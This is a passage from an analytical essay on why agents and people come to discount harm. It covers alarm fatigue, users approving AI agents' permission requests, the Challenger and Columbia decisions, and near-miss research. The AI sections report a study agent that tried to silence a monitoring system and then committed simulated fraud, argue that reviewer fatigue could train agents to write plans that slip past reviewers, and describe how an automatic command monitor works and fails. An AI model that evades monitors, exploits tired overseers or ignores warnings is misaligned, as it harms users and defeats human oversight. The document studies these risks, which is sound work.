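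A fixed boundary doesn't have this weakness. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) tests agents in 3,678 matched environments that vary the surroundings but not the task. One grader decides whether the agent finished the task, and another records seven kinds of failure, including changes to applications outside the task's scope. Because the task sets the scope, each such change counts equally, however often the agent has made it before. *ClashBench* (2026) similarly tests whether an agent succeeded by interfering with other useful work on the same computer.

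For files, the starting state is often a reasonable default, because comparing against it shows what the agent has overwritten or deleted. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 207 incidents and exploits, of which 44% involved writing to files, 39% deleting them and 17% leaking secrets. In 42% of the reports, the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on. Restoring the starting state isn't always possible. For example, a leaked password can't be made secret again.

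*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) instead adjusts the strength of the penalty during use. It builds on Turner and colleagues' comparison with a baseline action and provides a guarantee on how often undesirable outcomes occur in the long run. This could help a designer who has set the penalty too low. It wouldn't penalize damage that the baseline action would also have done, because that damage scores zero and the penalty's strength only multiplies the score.

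### Preferences that depend on expectations

In all these designs, somebody chooses the default, but people may also acquire one just by expecting something. An employee who expected a salary of $60,000 and gets $50,000 will probably feel a loss, even if they earned less before. In Kőszegi and Rabin's model, this sense of loss is added to the damage itself. If η, the weight on gains and losses, is 1 and losses count double as before, unexpected damage of 4 counts as 4 for the damage itself plus 2 × 4 for the loss, or 12 in total. Fully expected damage counts as 4, and damage the agent thought had a 50% chance of happening counts as 8.

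The drop from 12 to 4 exaggerates how much less the damage counts in a choice, because avoiding expected damage is a gain relative to what the agent expected. The delivery agent that had planned on the damage, and so kept to the shortcut, gains 2 for each unit of damage it avoids, 1 in ordinary worth and 1 as a gain over what it expected. It loses 3 for each unit of expected pay it gives up, so its *w* is 2/3. The agent that had expected no damage loses 3 for each unit of damage it causes or expected pay it gives up, so its *w* is 1.

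Once the agent fully expects the damage, *w* stops falling, however long the routine goes on. As long as losses count double, *w* stays above one half at any value of η. In this respect the model is much less worrying than a default that follows the agent's habits and stops at zero, which reduces *w* to 0.

*Reference-Dependent Risk Attitudes* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2007) extends the model and finds that people who expect to take a risk become less averse to that risk and to additional ones. An agent that had planned on a small chance of damage might therefore accept a larger one. For large risks, however, ordinary worth can matter much more than expectations, so the discount may be smallest where the stakes are highest. In another extension, Kőszegi and Rabin's *Reference-Dependent Consumption Plans*, people feel losses when their beliefs about future consumption change. Some of the extra penalty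 for damage would then come when the agent learns that damage is coming, much as forward simulation penalises an agent for lighting the fuse. All three models are about people's own money and consumption, and people may not adjust to harming others in the same way.

### Rewards that habituate

Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, asked why people would get used to good things at all, given that it makes them less happy. They gave simulated agents a reward made up of three parts:

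w₁ × r + w₂ × (r − Q) + w₃ × (r − ρ)

Here r is the task reward, Q is the value the agent already expected from its action, and ρ is an aspiration level that the designer sets. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are separate from the weight on harm. The researchers searched for the weights that gave agents the most task reward over their lifetimes.

Agents with the added parts learned faster and earned more than standard agents in many environments. Comparison with an aspiration helped by making the agents explore, and subtracting expectations supported this exploration, especially when rewards were rare or the environment kept changing.

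An aspiration could even help the delivery agent avoid harm. Suppose the agent has tried only the shortcut, which gives a reward of 6, and values the untried long way at 0. A standard agent usually keeps to the shortcut. If the agent's reward is just r − ρ and ρ is 8, the shortcut gives −2, less than the long way's 0, so the agent tries the long way. That gives −1, which is still negative but better than the shortcut.

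The added parts also had drawbacks. Dubey and colleagues treated an agent's modified reward as its happiness and found that the successful agents were less happy than standard ones. Agents did badly when their aspirations were too high. When the options were very similar, the added parts didn't improve performance and the agents stayed dissatisfied.

Subtracting expectations needn't reduce the weight on immediate damage, because the agent comes to expect its pay as well as the damage. With w₁ at 1, w₂ at 0.5 and w₃ at 0, the agent's reward is 1.5r − 0.5Q. If it has learned to value the shortcut at 6, another trip gives it a reward of 9 − 3 = 6, so the value stays at 6. The value of the long way likewise stays at 7, so the agent chooses the long way.

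The same rule does discount delayed damage. Suppose the damage of 4 comes three steps after the delivery. While the agent waits for the damage, it expects a negative value, and subtracting half of a negative number raises its reward. Once its values have settled, each step of delay multiplies the damage by γ/1.5. With γ at 0.99, that factor is 0.66, so after three steps the damage counts as only 1.15. The shortcut scores 8.85 and the agent takes it. A standard agent with the same γ would count the damage as 3.88, score the shortcut at 6.12 and go the long way.

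## Why repeated warnings lose their effect

A warning just before an action could help an agent that has forgotten a harm or come to treat it as normal. But people often respond less to a warning the more they see it. One reason is habituation. *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, by Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, follows earlier researchers in defining it as "decreased response to repeated stimulation". Habituation requires only repetition, so it can happen even if every warning is true. Another reason is that many alarms are false, and it makes sense to respond less to an alarm that is usually wrong.

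People who stop reading a warning, or stop trusting it, can cause avoidable damage even while their weight on harm, *w*, stays at 1. Those who stop reading it don't find out about the harm, and those who distrust it think the harm is unlikely. Both groups act on a low forecast of harm, although the forecast of those who distrust the warning may be correct.

### How often an alarm is right

Suppose people sometimes leave potted plants on an otherwise empty shortcut, so that 1 trip in 100 would crush some. The delivery agent has a sensor that sounds an alarm on 95% of those trips, but also on 10% of the trips when the way is clear. Over 10,000 trips, this gives:

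| | Plants in the way | Way clear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 990 | 1,085 |
| No alarm | 5 | 8,910 | 8,915 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 1,085 alarms, about 9%, are real. The agent still loses 3 units of gain by going the long way. If the plants are worth 4, the expected damage after an alarm is about 0.35, so even an agent that gives damage full weight should ignore the alarm. If they are worth 40, the expected damage is 3.5, so the agent should go the long way.

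A more sensitive sensor would hardly help. Even if it detected the plants every time, only 9.2% of alarms would be real. Cutting false alarms instead, from 10% of clear trips to 1%, would raise that share to 49%. Alarms also become less believable as the danger becomes rarer. If people left plants out on only 1 trip in 1,000, fewer than 1% of the original sensor's alarms would be real.

People may not weigh the stakes this carefully. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) mention a cruder habit, probability matching, in which people act on a signal about as often as acting on it proves useful. A driver who did this would go the long way after 9% of alarms and save the plants on about 8 of the 100 trips that threatened them. If the plants are worth 40, the driver should instead respond to every alarm.

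Habituation and distrust also need different remedies. A habituated person should notice a warning again after a rest, or when it looks different, even though neither makes the warning more reliable. Someone who distrusts a warning should start responding again only when it is right more often.

### Alarms in hospitals

The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, warned about alarm fatigue in *Medical device alarm safety in hospitals* (2013). It reported that a single patient's monitors can produce several hundred alarms a day, and estimated that 85 to 99% of them need no response from staff. Dried-out electrodes, misplaced sensors and limits that are too tight for the patient all set off alarms.

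In one case, a man in intensive care with a head injury had a rapidly rising heart rate and falling blood oxygen. These set off alarms, but staff did not respond until an hour later, when another alarm signalled that he had stopped breathing. He had suffered irreversible brain damage and died several days later.

The Joint Commission received reports of 98 alarm-related events over three and a half years, including 80 deaths, and it names alarm fatigue as the most common contributing factor. It warns that reporting is mostly voluntary, so the figures can't show how common such events are. They also can't show whether staff had habituated to the alarms or had learned that they were usually false. In 36 of the events, somebody had inappropriately turned an alarm off, which would stop even an attentive nurse from hearing it.

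Ancker and colleagues tried to separate the causes using records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. The clinicians' software showed them reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and alerts about drug interactions and allergies. A typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year and accepted about 19% of them, but accepted almost none of the drug alerts.

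One hypothesis was that clinicians are overloaded and struggle to pick out the useful alerts among many useless ones. The researchers counted a reminder as a repeat, and probably uninformative, if the same clinician had already seen it for the same patient that year. Acceptance was 30% lower for each extra reminder per visit, and 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of repeats. These are relative differences, so a clinician who would otherwise accept 20% of reminders would accept 14% or 18%, respectively. The number of patients a clinician saw made no clear difference.

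The other hypothesis was desensitisation, in which a new reminder works well at first and then loses its effect. Only one of the six new reminders the researchers could follow showed this pattern. That reminder was for flu vaccinations in older patients, and acceptance probably fell because more patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere as the season went on.

This is some evidence against simple habituation, but it isn't very strong. Clinicians who were already getting thousands of reminders a year may have stopped paying attention to reminders in general, so a new one would have had little effect even at first. Ancker and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

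The finding about repeats has a different weakness, because it compares clinicians with each other. If a reminder returns until somebody acts on it, clinicians who ignore reminders will see more repeats, so low acceptance would cause repeats even if repeats also lower acceptance. Clinicians dismissed 88% of a reminder's repeats for the same patient when they had dismissed it the first time, compared with 52% when they had accepted it. Some clinicians who kept dismissing a reminder may have stopped reading it, while others may have had a good reason that still applied.

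Interviews suggest that timing matters too. *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* reports that clinicians quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it for something else. The reminders Ancker and colleagues studied usually appeared at that moment. One interviewee said the alerts were so unhelpful that staff didn't rely on them and so felt no fatigue, which suggests that people can disregard a warning completely without being tired of it.

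Newer devices haven't removed the problem. The review *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* found mostly negative effects in 30 of the 48 studies that examined alerts. Staff sometimes ignored alarms that could have meant a patient was getting worse.

### Warnings that change their appearance

Research on computer security gives better evidence of habituation, because researchers can change how a warning looks without making it more or less reliable. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues found that activity in the brain's visual areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning, and fell further after that. The drop was smaller for polymorphic warnings, which change their appearance each time.

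Vance and colleagues followed this up by scanning 15 people's brains and tracking their eyes on five consecutive days. Each person saw 20 warnings that always looked the same and 20 that appeared in four versions, some with changes like a red background or a jiggling movement. Every warning appeared four times a day. The researchers also mixed in pictures the participants had never seen, to tell habituation from tiredness.

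Brain responses and eye movements both declined as people saw the warnings repeatedly, and only partly recovered overnight. Changing the warnings slowed the decline only modestly. Over the week, people looked at about 0.12 fewer points on an unchanging warning each time they saw it, compared with 0.09 fewer on a changing one.

People may look less at a repeated warning because they recognise the picture and can take it in with fewer glances, not because they are ignoring it. Brain activity can also fall while still carrying good information about what a person saw. The participants only had to rate how serious each warning was, so the scans can't show whether they would have acted on the warnings.

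A second experiment by Vance and colleagues tested this with 102 students over three weeks. The researchers built an app store, pretended someone else ran it, and asked the students to install and rank three apps each weekday. Before each installation, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. The students had passed a quiz on four permissions they must never accept, including permission to delete their photos and to record sound at any time. They saw fewer than five warnings a day on average, and more than a third of the warnings listed a forbidden permission.

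At first, students refused 87% of the apps with forbidden permissions. By the end, this had fallen to 55% among those who saw warnings with an unchanging design and 76% among those who saw changing designs. The unchanging design still listed different permissions each time, so people apparently paid less attention even to the permissions, which were the part that mattered. They were more likely to refuse after a break of at least a day, which also suggests habituation.

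Distrust may explain some of the decline. The apps were safe, so students who installed a forbidden one saw no harm and could have concluded that the warnings were exaggerated. (NASA drew a similar lesson from flights that survived known faults before it lost the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia.) But both groups had the same reason for distrust, and the designs carried no information about danger, so the 21-percentage-point difference between the groups is good evidence that habituation affected what people did. Either distrust or habituation could explain the 11-point fall that remained when the design kept changing.

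The students hadn't stopped caring about the permissions. In a survey at the end, they rated their concern about the forbidden ones at 6 out of 7 on average, compared with 2 for the permitted ones. This suggests that people can respond less to a warning while still thinking that the harm is serious, though it doesn't measure *w*, since people can express concern in a survey without giving anything up.

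### Air traffic controllers

False alarms don't always make people respond less. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined radar records for 497 alerts warning that two aircraft might get too close. Although 47% of the alerts were false, controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to miss a true one or respond late to it, and their aircraft were no more likely to get too close.

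Controllers often acted before the alert sounded. They watch the traffic themselves and can see a conflict developing without the alert. A nurse outside a patient's room may have only the alarm to rely on, and a student can't tell from an app's icon whether it will record their conversations.

These alerts were also right about half the time. At that rate, responding is worthwhile whenever a collision would be more than about twice as bad as having to check, which it obviously is. In the potted plant example, the detour is worthwhile only if the damage would be more than 11 times as bad as the detour. The result might not hold where nearly all alerts are false. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* reports that 313 of 315 conflict alerts from a West African system over 11 months were false.

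The rate also depends on what counts as a false alert. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts at similar American facilities were a nuisance, based on how long the alerts lasted and whether and when controllers responded. An alert can correctly identify a conflict and still be a nuisance if the controller has already dealt with it. Such an alert gives the controller no reason to think the system is wrong, so it may damage trust less than a false one.

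### People who approve an AI agent's actions

AI agents that write software or operate a computer often ask a person for permission before they run a command. People see these requests much more often than the app store warnings. If the requests appear for every command of a certain type, dangerous or not, they are also less informative than a bad alarm. If 1 such command in 1,000 is dangerous, 99.9% of the requests are false alarms.

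Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, accepted 93% of permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97%. These rates don't prove that people have stopped reading the requests, because most of the commands are probably safe. People did reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposed, but they may have done so because they would do the job differently, not because they saw a danger.

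Anthropic therefore ran a more direct test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

Habituation could explain the fall from 17% to 5%, but testers may also have learned that the requests were harmless, and those who reached 50 requests may have differed from the others. Habituation within the session can explain only part of the problem, since about five in six testers approved the dangerous command even early on. They may have had little reason to check, because they were working in a test environment rather than on their own projects. Anthropic also used the study to support a product, an automatic check that replaces most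 of the requests.

People start a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions in a mode that skips permission requests, which is like turning off a hospital alarm.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that the design of AI agents makes people worse at overseeing them. The person has to follow a long, fast-changing record of what the agent is doing, judge each step as an expert would, and also do their own work. Most steps need no intervention, so the person gets little practice at intervening and gradually loses the attention and skill to do it. Mitchell and colleagues call this "oversight degrades the overseer". They trace the idea to Bainbridge's 1983 work on automation, which found that operators of more capable machines are less prepared to take over.

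They also describe how reviewer fatigue could change the agent. Developers may treat approvals as evidence of success and use them in training. Because a tired reviewer approves plans that sound confident and are easy to skim, training could teach the agent to write such plans, which would give the reviewer even less reason to read closely.

This could lower the agent's weight on harm. Suppose the delivery agent's shortcut does damage of 40, and the agent learns from a reviewer who subtracts the full amount from its reward whenever they notice the damage. If the reviewer notices 17% of the time, the average penalty is 6.8, so the shortcut scores 3.2 and the agent goes the long way. If that rate falls to 5%, the average penalty is 2, so the shortcut scores 8 and the agent takes it. The agent's *w* has fallen from 0.17 to 0.05 because the reviewer notices the damage less often. Mitchell and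 colleagues argue for the feedback loop but didn't test it in an experiment, though each step is plausible.

One objection is that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for users to evaluate, whereas users must authorise an agent's actions while it is working. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt to the harder task.

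Their proposed remedies address both causes of ignored warnings. Giving reviewers breaks and rotating them between tasks should help with habituation, since responses partly recover after a rest. Asking for approval only for decisions that need human judgement, and so less often, would make each request more informative. Employers could also plant known errors to check whether reviewers catch them, which would give reviewers a reason to look. If 1 command in 1,000 is dangerous and the employer plants 20 more, reviewers should refuse about 2% of requests instead of 0.1%. Mitchell and colleagues warn that measuring reviewers is also workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the results to judge their performance.

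### Whether AI agents habituate

A language model could respond less to repeated warnings within one session, because its earlier actions and their results become part of the text it works from. If it has ignored ten warnings and nothing bad has happened, it may predict that the eleventh is harmless too. This differs from habituation in a brain, because the model's stored weights normally don't change while it is in use. Training could also teach a model to ignore warnings that carry no penalty, and a model whose memory stores mainly surprises might barely record a familiar warning.

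Anthropic's automatic check provides a little evidence about AI reviewers. The check uses a language model to decide whether to block a command, based on the user's messages and the agent's actions so far. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the study with paid testers, and this rate didn't fall in longer sessions. This result is encouraging, but the check has fixed instructions to look for danger and no task of its own to finish. An agent trying to complete a delivery has more reason to disregard a warning.

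Even this reviewer can give too much weight to past events. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent went beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to, for example because the user had approved a similar action earlier.

In *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how agents respond to warnings while pursuing a goal. "Toxic proactivity" is their term for an agent taking harmful steps to stay useful. In simulated settings such as healthcare and finance, an agent could finish a task in an acceptable or a harmful way. One agent, for example, had to choose between reporting a security breach and hiding it to protect a contract. A second language model simulated the environment and responded to each of the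 agent's steps.

The researchers varied the environment's response to harmful steps and counted how often the agent, Qwen3-235B, finished in the harmful way. They also ran a preliminary experiment with a different standard setting.

| Response to harmful steps | Main experiment | Preliminary experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked them | 64.1% | 79.7% |
| Gave strong warnings but allowed them | 70.3% | 90.8% |
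| Gave mild warnings and allowed them | 98.7% | 93.5% |

Stronger warnings reduced harm in both experiments, but by 28 percentage points in one and less than 3 in the other. The effect evidently depends a lot on the details of the simulation. The agent also had instructions to put its goal first even if that meant bypassing restrictions, which pushed it towards harm. A high rate of harm here therefore doesn't show that the agent would disregard warnings under ordinary instructions.

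The experiment varied the strength of the warnings but not how many the agent had already seen, so it doesn't show whether agents habituate. In one transcript that Wang and colleagues published, an agent tried to silence a monitoring system, and the environment refused and flagged the matter for an immediate audit. The agent then committed securities fraud anyway, after acknowledging in its reasoning that this carried a high risk. Because it had taken in the warning, habituation can't explain the fraud.

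A direct test could give agents the same warning 1, 10 or 50 times before a decision in which ignoring it would do serious damage in the simulation. The earlier warnings would all prove true for some agents and mostly false for others. The researchers would then reword the warning for half the agents in each group. If agents responded less after 50 true warnings, and new wording restored the response, that would be good evidence of something like habituation. If they responded less only after false warnings, whatever the wording, they would probably be judging the warnings by how often they had been true.

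Designers can also make repeated warnings count for more. When Claude Code's automatic check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the program goes back to asking a person for approval. The agent can't keep retrying until the check lets an action through, although the person may by then be used to saying yes.

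## How organisations came to accept known hazards

The engineers who looked after the space shuttle's boosters inspected the rubber seals after flights, measured the damage, ran tests and wrote reports. They had not tuned out the warnings, but NASA kept launching. On 28 January 1986 the seals in one joint failed, destroying the shuttle Challenger and killing its crew of seven.

### Damage that became normal

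Each space shuttle booster was a stack of steel segments filled with solid fuel. Two rubber O-rings, about a quarter of an inch thick, sealed every joint, and putty kept hot gas away from them. Neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, expected the gas to reach the rings, according to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986). But in a 1977 test, pressure slightly opened a joint that it should have tightened, and Leon Ray, a NASA engineer, reported that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable.

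The table lists the main damage on later flights, with erosion in thousandths of an inch. Field joints are those crews assemble at the launch site, and nozzle joints are where the nozzle attaches.

| Flight | Damage | Response |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | A field-joint ring lost 53 | Nobody raised it at the top-level review for the next flight |
| February 1984 | Rings in two joints eroded | NASA accepted the possibility of erosion, which Thiokol calculated could reach 90 |
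| January 1985 | Hot gas got past the first ring in two field joints | Thiokol called this "not desirable but … acceptable" |
| April 1985 | A nozzle-joint ring lost 171 and never sealed, and the ring behind it lost 32 | NASA imposed a launch constraint, then waived it for six flights in a row |

In December 1982, NASA officially stopped counting the second ring as a reliable backup, because pressure could bend the joint away from it. Many managers kept relying on it. In February 1985, the one-page summary for NASA's most senior reviewers still gave redundancy as a reason to accept the damage.

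In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance, in which a group comes to treat a known departure from its safety standards as acceptable. This can happen without anyone being careless. In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, Vaughan describes engineers who worked out what had gone wrong and tried to fix it. Their fixes seemed to work because the shuttle kept returning safely.

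One precaution, a leak test, made the damage more common. Before launch, technicians pumped air between the two rings. They later raised the pressure to 200 pounds per square inch, because at lower pressures the putty could hide a leaking ring. But the extra pressure blew holes in the putty, which let through jets of hot gas. The Rogers Commission's records show heat or damage in the field joints on one of the first nine flights and six of the next fifteen. The share of flights with nozzle joint problems rose from 12% to 56% and then to 88% as the pressure went up. NASA and Thiokol both knew that the test could cause this damage. They may have been right to accept it, since a ring that never seals is worse than an eroded one, but they clearly tolerated damage that they expected from their own actions.

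### How the standard moved

The process began with damage that had no serious consequences. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, compared the reasoning that followed to Russian roulette, because NASA took each safe return as a reason to worry less about the next flight. Twenty-four flights came before Challenger's last. If each had a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, all 24 would succeed about 38% of the time, so their success was weak evidence that the risk was lower than that.

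NASA and Thiokol then replaced the original standard, which allowed no erosion, with one that allowed some. Thiokol calculated in 1984 that gas jets could remove at most 90 thousandths of an inch from a ring, and a ring with 95 thousandths missing had still sealed in a laboratory test, a margin of about 5%. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, later described the margin as a factor of two and a half. He was comparing the worst damage so far to a field-joint ring, 53 thousandths, with the 125 thousandths missing from a ring that sealed in a later test. Both calculations are correct, but Mulloy's treated the worst damage so far as the worst that could happen.

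Next, NASA began judging new damage against the damage it had already accepted. Reviewers asked whether a problem was within their experience, and each eroded O-ring widened the range of damage that counted as familiar. In effect, the reporting system filtered damage by how surprising it was. The Rogers Commission found that major problems dropped out of the system because NASA kept tracking only those "outside the data base" of earlier flights.

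The launch constraint of 1985 is good evidence of this. A constraint is a formal hold that applies until engineers fix a problem or justify flying with it. When the astronaut Sally Ride, another member of the Commission, asked why Mulloy had imposed one for the nozzle joint but not the field joints, he answered that erosion of a second ring was new, whereas NASA had been seeing erosion of first rings for some time. Yet the field joints were more dangerous, because their second ring was less likely to work as a backup, and the Rogers Commission traced the accident to one of them. A briefing for NASA headquarters in August 1985 described the weakness of this backup as "most critical" and still concluded that it was safe to fly.

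The launch constraint also nearly disappeared from the records. In December 1985, Thiokol asked NASA to close the O-ring problems, although its engineers were still looking for a solution. Brian Russell, who had drafted the request, told the Commission he did it "because I was asked to do it." NASA's tracking system marked the problem closed five days before the launch, an entry Mulloy called a mistake.

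By the time of the Challenger accident in January 1986, anyone who wanted to stop a launch had to prove that it was unsafe. On the evening before the accident, with freezing weather forecast, Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest flight so far. NASA managers objected strongly. During a break in the teleconference, a senior Thiokol manager told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Thiokol then reversed its recommendation. Lund told the Rogers Commission that Thiokol normally had to show that it was ready to fly, but that evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready".

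### The flights missing from the chart

The teleconference also relied on a misleading chart of damage against temperature. *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley, 1989) reproduces it. The chart showed the seven flights with damage to field-joint rings, at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F. The points formed a rough U, so cold didn't seem to matter. The chart left out the undamaged flights because people thought those flights were uninformative about the effect of temperature.

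Most of the evidence that cold endangered the shuttle's O-rings came from the flights without damage. The Rogers Commission counted damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 300. People who study only anomalies tend to leave out undamaged rings because they are unsurprising, and here that omission hid the danger of launching in the cold.

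Thiokol also had evidence that didn't depend on flight records. In 1985 its engineers squeezed O-rings between metal plates and then moved the plates apart, as pressure would in a joint. At 100°F the rubber stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F it still hadn't regained contact when the engineers stopped the test after ten minutes. Challenger's joints were at about 31°F at launch.

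Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley estimated that the chance of a catastrophic joint failure was at least 13% at 31°F, compared with about 2% at 60°F. The estimate for 31°F is uncertain because it extrapolates 22 degrees below the coldest earlier flight. But if it is roughly right, launching Challenger was reckless even though the launch would probably have succeeded. The managers asked for proof that it would fail, which nobody could have given them beforehand.

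### Pressure, silence and hindsight

Vaughan rejects the more familiar explanation that managers overruled their engineers to keep to a schedule. According to *The Challenger Launch Decision*, The Field Guide's summary of her book, the book mainly aims to refute the story that managers knowingly took a dangerous gamble.

The testimony does give the familiar explanation some support. Commission staff asked about a remark by Mulloy that NASA wouldn't be able to launch until April. The engineer Roger Boisjoly felt that Thiokol's managers were under great pressure. Thiokol also depended on NASA for the contract, and Boisjoly had warned that the company might lose it. Jerry Mason, the senior Thiokol manager in the discussion, said that NASA's comments hadn't much affected his thinking, though he had an obvious reason to say so.

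Several engineers never came to see the damage as normal. Boisjoly wrote in July 1985 that a field-joint failure would be a catastrophe, and Robert Ebeling told colleagues that Thiokol should stop shipping boosters until it had solved the problem. Nobody invited a safety representative to the teleconference. The most senior NASA managers didn't know about the constraint, the six waivers or the engineers' objections, and the Rogers Commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known everything. These managers may have given the danger full weight, with *w* at 1, but worked from a forecast that was far too low. Vaughan's account allows for this. PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a summary for people who work on patient safety, lists the scattering of knowledge among separate groups as one of its two main causes.

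Gradual acceptance and schedule pressure probably reinforced each other. Managers had an argument for flying from years of approvals, and a reason to use it because of the schedule. When Thiokol objected on the evening before the launch, Mulloy answered with essentially the same argument NASA had written down in 1982.

Hindsight makes the danger look clearer than it was. *The Challenger Accident*, a chapter of NASA's history of the center that managed the boosters, notes that the Commission considered the accident predictable. At the time, though, the rings were one concern among many. Michael Weeks, who in 1983 approved flying without a reliable second ring, recalled the booster as among the least worrying parts of the shuttle. Hindsight is a weaker excuse for the handling of the chart and the rubber test, because the records of undamaged flights and the test results were available before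 the launch.

### Foam strikes and Columbia

NASA redesigned the joint, but in February 2003 it lost another shuttle, Columbia, and its seven crew. Insulating foam had broken off the external fuel tank during launch and damaged the wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *History As Cause* (2003) treats both accidents as cases of normalisation of deviance. Foam may have come off on every mission. The piece that hit Columbia's wing came from an area that had shed foam on 10% of the flights with usable pictures or other visible evidence.

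NASA knew by the time of the Challenger investigation that foam could damage the shuttle. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board says Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle program manager, told the Rogers Commission that large pieces of foam had damaged an orbiter, and that NASA had put a camera on the next flight and found the cause. Aldrich offered this as an example of how well the program managed risk. Seventeen years later, according to Spaceflight Now's *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Findings*, NASA still didn't fully understand why foam came off on almost all flights.

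So NASA had learned to fix a dangerous joint, but not to keep treating recurring damage as a warning. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that people throughout the organisation tolerated foam problems "without sufficient engineering justification". *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight* reports that the board also blamed tight resources and schedule pressure, so the case doesn't settle the dispute about causes.

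This acceptance may be reversible. Design World describes research by Peter Madsen, who found that NASA recorded near misses better, and used them more, when its leaders stressed safety and the importance of its projects. Columbia flew when people were reporting few near misses. Recent disasters might partly explain the link between leaders' emphasis and reporting, since a disaster could make leaders talk about safety and also make staff report more.

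### Near misses in experiments

Experiments can test whether near misses, in which only luck prevents a failure, make people take more risks when they are under no time pressure. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students, NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a failure or a near miss. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and significantly differently after a failure.

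Dillon and Tinsley then tested whether near misses affect people's own choices. In one experiment, two groups read the same data on failures, and one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. Across this second set of studies, people with near-miss information chose riskier options. They seemed to feel safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the chance of failure.

This comes closer than the shuttle cases to showing a lower weight on harm. Suppose somebody thinks a shortcut has a 10% chance of doing damage of 40, so the expected damage is 4. After several lucky trips they still put the chance at 10%, but they choose as if the expected damage were 2.8. This could mean that *w* has fallen to 0.7, or that they now think the damage would be 28 rather than 40 and *w* is still 1. In *Close encounters*, Dillon favours something like the second explanation, in which near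 misses change how dangerous the consequences seem. Asking participants to estimate both the chance and the size of the damage would help tell the two apart.

Expertise doesn't seem to stop near misses from making people less cautious. In *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) compared members of the public with specialists in risk and natural disasters. In both groups, people who had narrowly escaped a flood chose less insurance than people who hadn't, and some chose none. People who had escaped an earlier hurricane by chance were also less willing to evacuate.

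A near miss can also make people more careful, depending on how they interpret it. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and more precautions when they saw it as one that almost happened. The pattern appeared in decisions about evacuating a home, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water.

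In *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, Dillon and Tinsley (2015) told some participants about a near miss that did no damage, told others about one with obvious bad consequences, and gave the rest no history of near misses. Only the harmless near miss made people less likely to protect themselves from a hurricane. It seems to have done this by making them more optimistic, as their general willingness to take risks didn't change.

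Thiokol's engineers and managers reacted differently to the January 1985 flight. Boisjoly, an engineer, saw that the grease behind a ring had turned as black as coal, and he became more worried, while the managers saw that the joint had held. Individual differences in how people interpret near misses may explain part of this. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* describes a ten-question scale, developed with 298 people, that measures whether people tend to see near misses as signs of safety or of danger. Scores on the scale predicted how people responded to a disaster scenario.

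Most of this evidence comes from imagined situations, and people may behave differently in real storms. Dillon mentions a 1998 study by Dow and Cutter of South Carolina, which Hurricane Bertha missed in 1996. People's unnecessary evacuations for Bertha had little influence on whether they left for Hurricane Fran later that year. People deciding whether to evacuate also don't cause hurricanes, so these studies don't show whether people discount harm because they cause it.

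### How far a learning algorithm does the same

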